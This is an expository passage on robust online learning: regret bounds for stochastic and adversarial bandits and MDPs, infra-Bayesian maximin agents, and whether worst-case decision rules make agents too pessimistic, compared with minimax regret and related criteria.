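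A learner usually has to estimate the transitions too, and the estimation errors alone normally add about $\sqrt T$ to the regret. Jin, Huang and Luo (2021) showed in *The best of both worlds* that on random losses these errors are at most a fraction of the regret plus a term polynomial in $\log T$, so the self-bounding argument still works. Their learner re-estimates the transitions whenever its number of visits to some state-action pair doubles, and it lowers the estimated losses of pairs it has little data on. Its regret is of order $(\log T)^2$ on random losses and $\sqrt T$ on adversarial ones.

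However, the factors in front are very large. With ten steps, twenty states, two actions and gaps of 0.1, the bound for random losses becomes smaller than the $\sqrt T$ bound only after roughly $10^{21}$ episodes, ignoring constants and the logarithms in the $\sqrt T$ bound.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers pursued the same aim in harder settings. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) considers learners that see only aggregate losses, and *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers losses that can occasionally be extreme. For bandits, *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret Simultaneously in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) adds regret bounds that shrink when the best arm has a low total loss. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) addresses corruption in problems where the expected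 loss is linear in the arm's features.

### When the transitions change

The MDP algorithms above allow adversarial losses but require fixed transition probabilities. For example, the price of fish could change arbitrarily from trip to trip, but the probabilities for the current would have to stay the same. Without such a restriction, regret against the best policy can be exponential in the length of an episode, as in the combination lock example.

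Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, let the transitions vary and measure the variation by $C^P$, the sum over all episodes and steps of the largest distance between the actual transition probabilities and those of one fixed model. The regret is of order $\sqrt T + C^P$ even if the losses are adversarial and the learner doesn't know $C^P$. A refined version replaces $\sqrt T$ with $U + \sqrt{UC}$ when that is smaller, but requires $C^P$ in advance.

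Each four-day fishing trip adds at most 8 to $C^P$, so if the current departs from its usual odds on 1,000 trips out of a million, the extra regret is at most of order 8,000. But if an adversary controls the current on every trip, $C^P$ can grow in proportion to the number of trips, and the bound guarantees nothing.

Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, avoid this by specifying where the adversary can act. In their model, the transitions are arbitrary at $\Lambda$ fixed steps of each episode and follow unknown but constant probabilities at the others. If the learner knows which steps these are and they are consecutive, its regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is of order

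$$H\sqrt{K S^3 A^{\Lambda+1}}$$

against the best policy whose actions depend only on the current state and step. With two actions, 30 steps and two adversarial steps, the factor $A^{\Lambda+1}$ is 8, whereas the lower bound for the combination lock contained $2^{30}$, about a billion. A learner that doesn't know which steps are adversarial can still achieve regret of order $K^{2/3}$.

Knowing which steps are regular is a kind of partial hypothesis, and here it allows the learner to still be compared with the best policy. However, the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of adversarial steps.

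### Total corruption compared with a partial hypothesis

A corruption budget measures how far the whole process departs from randomness, while a partial hypothesis specifies which features stay regular. Which of the two is more useful depends on the environment.

In the earlier bandit with a safe arm that pays 0.5 and a second arm with an expected reward between 0.3 and 0.9, a learner that always plays the safe arm has no robust regret and earns 500,000 in a million rounds. If the second arm pays 0.7 on average, independently each round, Tsallis-INF earns at least 699,594 in expectation. If an adversary controls the second arm, the expected reward of Tsallis-INF is still at most 5,658 below that of the better arm, and therefore at most 5,658 below the maximin value. With so few arms, Tsallis-INF does well in both cases without a partial hypothesis.

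The traffic lights, by contrast, have about 2.8 million possible settings if each of the four durations can be any whole number of seconds from 20 to 60. Even with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound $4\sqrt{KT}+1$ falls below $T$ only after about 45 million days. The logarithmic bound doesn't help, because residents may change their destinations every day, and $C$ then grows in proportion to $T$.

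Under the partial hypothesis, the city needs only the two average trip totals, which it can measure every day regardless of the light settings. Suppose the daily counts have means of 0.9 and 0.1, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.05. After 100 days, the typical errors in the estimated averages are 0.01 and 0.005, which would change the best green time by about one second and the guaranteed loss of 5.38 by about 0.002.

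Residents may react to the lights, so the city can't tell from the counts under one setting what would have happened under another. If residents chose their destinations without looking at the lights, the city could calculate from each day's counts how every other setting would have performed. It could then use Hedge on all 2.8 million settings, with regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings.

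For robust bandits, Kosoy proves that IUCB's robust regret can be logarithmic when there is a positive gap, suitably defined. One example is a repeated zero-sum game in which the learner sees the opponent's moves, where the standard bound for Exp3 is of order $\sqrt T$. IUCB's regret is still measured against the maximin value.

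## Does assuming the worst make an agent too pessimistic?

A maximin agent plans as if an adversary controlled everything its hypotheses leave open. But most of what people fail to model, such as the weather, isn't hostile. The agent could therefore turn down large gains to protect itself from an adversary that doesn't exist.

### The objection

Readers have raised this concern in forum discussions of infra-Bayesianism. One remarked that people don't choose plans by how well they would turn out if the planner had a stroke in the next few seconds. Another asked whether a "maximally paranoid" agent must do worse than a Bayesian in any environment that isn't hostile.

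A third reader worried about hypotheses that are too loose to guide a choice. Suppose a chess player knows only that the next position will be legal. Being checkmated is legal, so every move has the same worst case, and the player has no reason to prefer any move.

Loose hypotheses can also make an agent refuse good bets. Suppose someone offers even odds on each of a series of bits. The agent suspects that 1s are a little more common, but its hypothesis doesn't constrain the bits. Either side of the bet then loses in the worst case, so the agent declines both. In the comments on the forum post *a very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*, its author notes that people often refuse such bets too, and agrees with Kosoy that a decision theory may allow it. But an agent that refuses thousands of favorable bets misses a substantial total gain.

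*Knightian uncertainty*, a forum post that rejects the maximin rule altogether, adds that a maximin agent isn't even cautious in the ordinary sense. In its example, an agent called Perry must choose a drawer without knowing which of two boxes it faces. Perry is too defensive about this uncertainty and plans for Box 1 because that box is strictly worse. But within Box 1 it maximizes expected utility, as any Bayesian would, so it takes drawer A even though that gamble loses $1,000 99% of the time.

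Maximin protects an agent from a bad choice of probabilities by the adversary, but not from bad luck once those probabilities are fixed. Whether it is too pessimistic depends on what the designer lets the adversary choose.

### When every action looks equally bad

The chess problem has a simple answer if the agent holds several partial hypotheses with prior weights. Let hypothesis $M_i$ have weight $w_i$. The agent can choose the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

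$$\sum_i w_i \min_{\mu\in M_i} E_{\mu,\pi}[U],$$

where $U$ is its total utility. A hypothesis under which every policy has the same worst case adds the same amount to every total, so it has no effect on the choice. The player who also holds a more informative hypothesis about the opponent will simply act on that one.

Defenders of infra-Bayesianism answer the stroke example similarly. One of the agent's hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that hypothesis and plan accordingly.

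A hypothesis affects the choice when some policies limit the damage. Suppose that, under a hostile hypothesis, an adversary can turn any unused fuel against the agent. Working normally is worth 1 under the ordinary hypothesis and 0 under the hostile one, while burning all the fuel first is worth 0.3 under both. If the hostile hypothesis has weight $w$, working normally is worth $1-w$, so the agent burns its fuel only if $w$ is above 0.7.

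If the designer instead puts the same two possibilities into a single set without weights, the worst case of working normally is 0 and the agent always burns its fuel, which is absurd. So much of the pessimism that critics fear comes from putting far-fetched dangers in the same credal set as ordinary conditions.

### Raising the floor

The maximin value is only a guaranteed minimum, and an agent may earn much more when conditions are good. Adding a more informative hypothesis to the class raises that minimum whenever the hypothesis is true. For example, if each of the earlier even-odds bets wins or loses 1, the agent could add the hypothesis that every bit is 1 with probability at least 0.6, regardless of the previous bits. If that hypothesis is true, betting on 1 earns at least 0.2 per round on average. If the agent runs Hedge with two experts, "always bet on 1" and "never bet", its regret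 over 10,000 rounds is at most 118. Its expected gain is therefore at least 1,882 if the new hypothesis is true, and it loses at most 118 if an adversary chooses the bits.

The agent doesn't need to be confident in the new hypothesis to benefit. It makes some bets, and it stops if they keep losing.

This answers the objection only to the extent that the designer can supply useful hypotheses. A useful hypothesis has to be in the hypothesis class, and a learner for the whole class has to exist. Critics doubt that a manageable class will be enough, and suspect that hypotheses good enough for a complicated world would have to be too detailed to be practical. The non-technical introduction reports no known strong results on performance in general environments and expresses skepticism that many will follow.

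### Good luck can excuse mistakes

A guaranteed minimum total reward also allows some odd behavior when the agent earns more than that minimum. The non-technical introduction gives an example in which an agent guesses bits one at a time. The bit at position $n$ is 1 if $n$ is square-free (no square larger than 1 divides it) and 0 otherwise, so every fourth bit is 0. The agent's hypotheses are rules that a finite-state machine can express, such as "every fourth bit is 0 and the rest can be 0 or 1".

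The adversary in this example knows the agent's full policy and can make it guess wrong on every bit the rules leave open. The rule about every fourth bit therefore guarantees only 25% correct guesses. Similar rules for multiples of 9, 25 and so on raise that guarantee, but never above about 39%, the share of positions divisible by a square larger than 1.

An agent that always guesses 1 is right about 61% of the time. It easily satisfies the guarantee, even though it gets every fourth bit wrong. An agent that guessed 0 on every fourth bit and 1 on the rest would be right 86% of the time.

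The post's author finds this unsatisfying and would have preferred a proof that the agent learns the fourth bits. According to the post, Kosoy's answer is that overall success at achieving one's goals matters, and particular actions are only a means to it. A comment under the post adds that a wrong guess might make other bits easier to guess, in which case an agent would be right to sacrifice the fourth bits.

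That is a good reason not to require correct guesses for the fourth bits in every environment. In this one, though, the guesses don't affect the bits, so the agent gains nothing by giving up 25 percentage points.

When guesses have no such effect, the betting methods for forecasting can limit the number of wrong guesses. A gambler that bets only on the fourth bits, with a weight of 0.01, keeps the forecaster's total error on those bits below 6.7. If the agent always guesses the value to which the forecaster gives the higher probability, each wrong guess adds at least one half to that total. The agent therefore gets at most 13 of the fourth bits wrong, regardless of its luck on the other bits.

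In a related forum example, an agent has burned its hand on a hot stove many times. If something unrelated goes unexpectedly well, the agent could touch the stove again and still receive more than its guaranteed reward. A reply argued that natural algorithms wouldn't do this, because they follow the best policy of some plausible hypothesis and would touch the stove only if touching it helped under that hypothesis.

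### An agent that ignores the better arm

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small maximin agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. They first checked that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when its hypotheses leave nothing for an adversary to choose. The two agents' curves coincided in four ordinary two-armed bandits.

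They then gave it a bandit with two arms that pay 1 or 0. The first arm's success rate is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, possibly an adversary, sets both rates each round. The guaranteed expected payoffs are 0.3 and 0.4, so the maximin agent always pulls the second arm.

The maximin agent did better in the experiment in the sense that its largest possible shortfall is smaller. At worst, it earns 0.3 per round less than the better arm, when the rates are 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that always pulls the first arm can earn 0.5 less, when the rates are 0.3 and 0.8. This is weak evidence against Bayesian agents, because the one in the experiment had a prior that put all its weight on a single corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also choose the second arm.

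More tellingly, the maximin agent ignores its experience. Even if it saw the first arm give a higher reward round after round, it would stay with the second. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, arguing that an adversary might make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switches.

But a learner can exploit the first arm and still be safe against this trick, much as Tsallis-INF did well in the earlier bandit with a safe arm. The argument is easy to spell out for Exp3. Treat the adversary as a rule that sets each arm's expected reward from the history so far, and let $r_t(x)$ be that reward for arm $x$ in round $t$. With $K$ arms, rewards between 0 and 1 and a suitable learning rate, Exp3 has a regret of at most $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$ against any fixed arm. Let $x^*$ be the arm with the highest guaranteed value, $V$. Then

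$$E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(x_t)\Bigr] \;\ge\; E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(x^*)\Bigr] - \sqrt{2KT\ln K} \;\ge\; TV - \sqrt{2KT\ln K}.$$

The last step holds because arm $x^*$ has an expected reward of at least $V$ in every round if the hypothesis is true. So Exp3 has a robust regret of order $\sqrt T$ without using the hypothesis. Kosoy calls matching the best fixed arm a relatively "modest" goal, but with few arms it is enough to imply the maximin guarantee.

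For two arms and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 1,665. The totals compare as follows.

| Success rates | Expected reward, always second arm | Expected reward of Exp3, at least |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.3, second 0.4 | 400,000 | 398,335 |
| First 0.7, second 0.4 | 400,000 | 698,335 |
| First 0.7 for half the rounds, then 0.3; second 0.4 | 400,000 | 498,335 |
| First 0.3, second 0.8 | 800,000 | 798,335 |

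The third row shows the trick that Aryal and colleagues describe. The trick fails because the learner sees the first arm's reward only when it pulls that arm, so the adversary can lure it there only by giving it real rewards. Whatever the adversary does, Exp3 earns at most 1,665 less than the agent that always pulls the second arm, and it may earn about 300,000 more.

So the pessimism in this experiment comes from this particular agent, which maximizes the worst case exactly and therefore can't make even one exploratory pull. A learner could take advantage of good conditions and still meet the benchmark.

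The reward lost to exploring does matter when there are few rounds. Over 100 rounds, always pulling the second arm guarantees 40, whereas the bound for Exp3 guarantees only about 23. With millions of arms, or states that depend on past actions, matching the best fixed choice may be impossible.

### When exploring is dangerous

Aryal and colleagues' other bandit contains a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may also be *safe* or *risky*. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The maximin agent assigns probabilities to which arm is which, but not to whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky. Greedy agents choose the arm that currently looks best, while Thompson sampling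 adds some random exploration.

Regret here is relative to the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risky | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Maximin | none | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
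| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Maximin | none | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the maximin agent does far better than a Bayesian that is badly wrong about the danger, but no better than a greedy Bayesian that is right about it. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian.

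These figures fit a catastrophe probability of 1% per pull and runs of 100 rounds. Each pull of the trapped arm then adds 9.6 to expected regret, and each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4. A median regret of 39.6 means the maximin agent spent 99 of its 100 rounds on the worse arm. Aryal and colleagues concede that their agent's regret remains linear.

We can use the same numbers to calculate how much of this caution is specific to maximin. If an agent has learned which arm gives a reward more often and assigns the risky world a probability of $q$, the expected reward of that arm is $0.7 - 10q$, compared with 0.3 for the other. A greedy Bayesian therefore avoids it whenever $q$ is above 4%. A Bayesian that considered the two kinds of world equally likely would have been just as cautious and safe as the maximin agent. The experiment compares a prior far above this threshold with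 one below it.

If we treat the medians as averages, the maximin agent does better overall than the Bayesian with a 1% prior whenever more than about 6% of worlds are risky. So it's a reasonable choice for a designer who has no idea how common risky worlds are, but a poor one for a designer who has good reason to think they're rare.

The second designer can put that knowledge into the hypothesis. If the credal set allows the probability of a risky world to be anything up to 3%, the better-paying arm has a worst-case expected reward of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, and the maximin agent takes it. Aryal and colleagues' agent was so cautious because its set allowed probabilities up to 100%.

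Exp3 doesn't help here, because its regret bound grows in proportion to the range of rewards. That range is now 1,001, so over 100 rounds the bound is about 16,700, while pulling the trapped arm every time gives a regret of only 960. When one mistake can outweigh everything the agent might gain in its lifetime, no learner can test whether the danger is real without risking a large loss, and irreversible mistakes are the extreme case.

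### Other decision rules

Decision theorists have proposed less pessimistic rules for choosing without probabilities. One of them, *minimax regret*, picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best available option is smallest. Suppose an agent makes a single pull in Aryal and colleagues' first bandit, choosing the first arm with probability $q$. Its expected shortfall is at most $0.3(1-q)$ if the first arm is better and at most $0.5q$ if the second is. Minimax regret sets $q = 0.375$, which makes the larger of these bounds as small as possible. The expected shortfall is then at most 0.1875, compared with 0.3 for an agent that always pulls the second arm, but the guaranteed reward drops from 0.4 to 0.3625.

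The best-known defect of this rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose there are two possible environments, and the agent has to pick one option outright:

| Option | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 9 | – | 8 |

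Without C, the agent picks A. Once C is available, it picks B, even though the rewards for A and B have not changed. Minimax regret can also fail to guide an agent. In the combination lock with a secret code, nearly every policy has a largest regret close to the full reward, so the agent faces the same problem as in the chess example.

Minimax regret can be expressed as a form of maximin. In Kosoy's 2018 extension, environments belong to a hypothesis by degrees. If each environment's degree is the best expected utility achievable in it, a maximin agent with that hypothesis minimizes its largest regret, but this hypothesis depends on the agent's utility function as well as on the world.

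The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by giving weight $\beta$ to its best case and $1-\beta$ to its worst. In the earlier choice between a safe arm with a reward of 0.5 and an arm with an average reward between 0.3 and 0.9, the second arm scores $0.3 + 0.6\beta$, so the agent prefers it if $\beta$ is above one third. But the agent is then no longer guaranteed the maximin value of 0.5. If the second arm's reward is always 0.3, an agent that keeps following the rule gets 200,000 less over a million rounds than it would from the safe arm. The problem also doesn't determine what $\beta$ should be. And when a hypothesis is so loose that every action has the same worst case and the same best case, neither Hurwicz's rule nor maximin can choose between them.

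Pathak suggested a different use of credal sets in a forum comment. Let $C$ be a set of probability distributions over environments, and require a policy $\pi$ to keep

$$\max_{\zeta\in C} E_{\mu\sim\zeta}\bigl[\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\mu)\bigr]$$

small, where the regret in each environment is the ordinary kind, relative to the best policy for that environment. If $C$ has one member, this is the Bayesian's average regret. If $C$ contains every distribution, it is the largest regret in any environment.

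In the trap bandit, suppose $C$ allows the share of risky worlds to be anything up to 5%. If we again treat the medians as averages, the worst-case regret is about 31 for the greedy Bayesian with a 1% prior and about 40 for the cautious agent, so the Bayesian does better by Pathak's criterion. Maximin still avoids the better-paying arm, because that arm's worst-case expected reward is 0.2. Pathak's criterion leads to a less cautious choice here because it counts the gains an agent misses in safe worlds. But it still compares the agent with the best policy for each environment, and in some cases no learner can come close to that policy. Pathak asked what results exist for this kind of regret.
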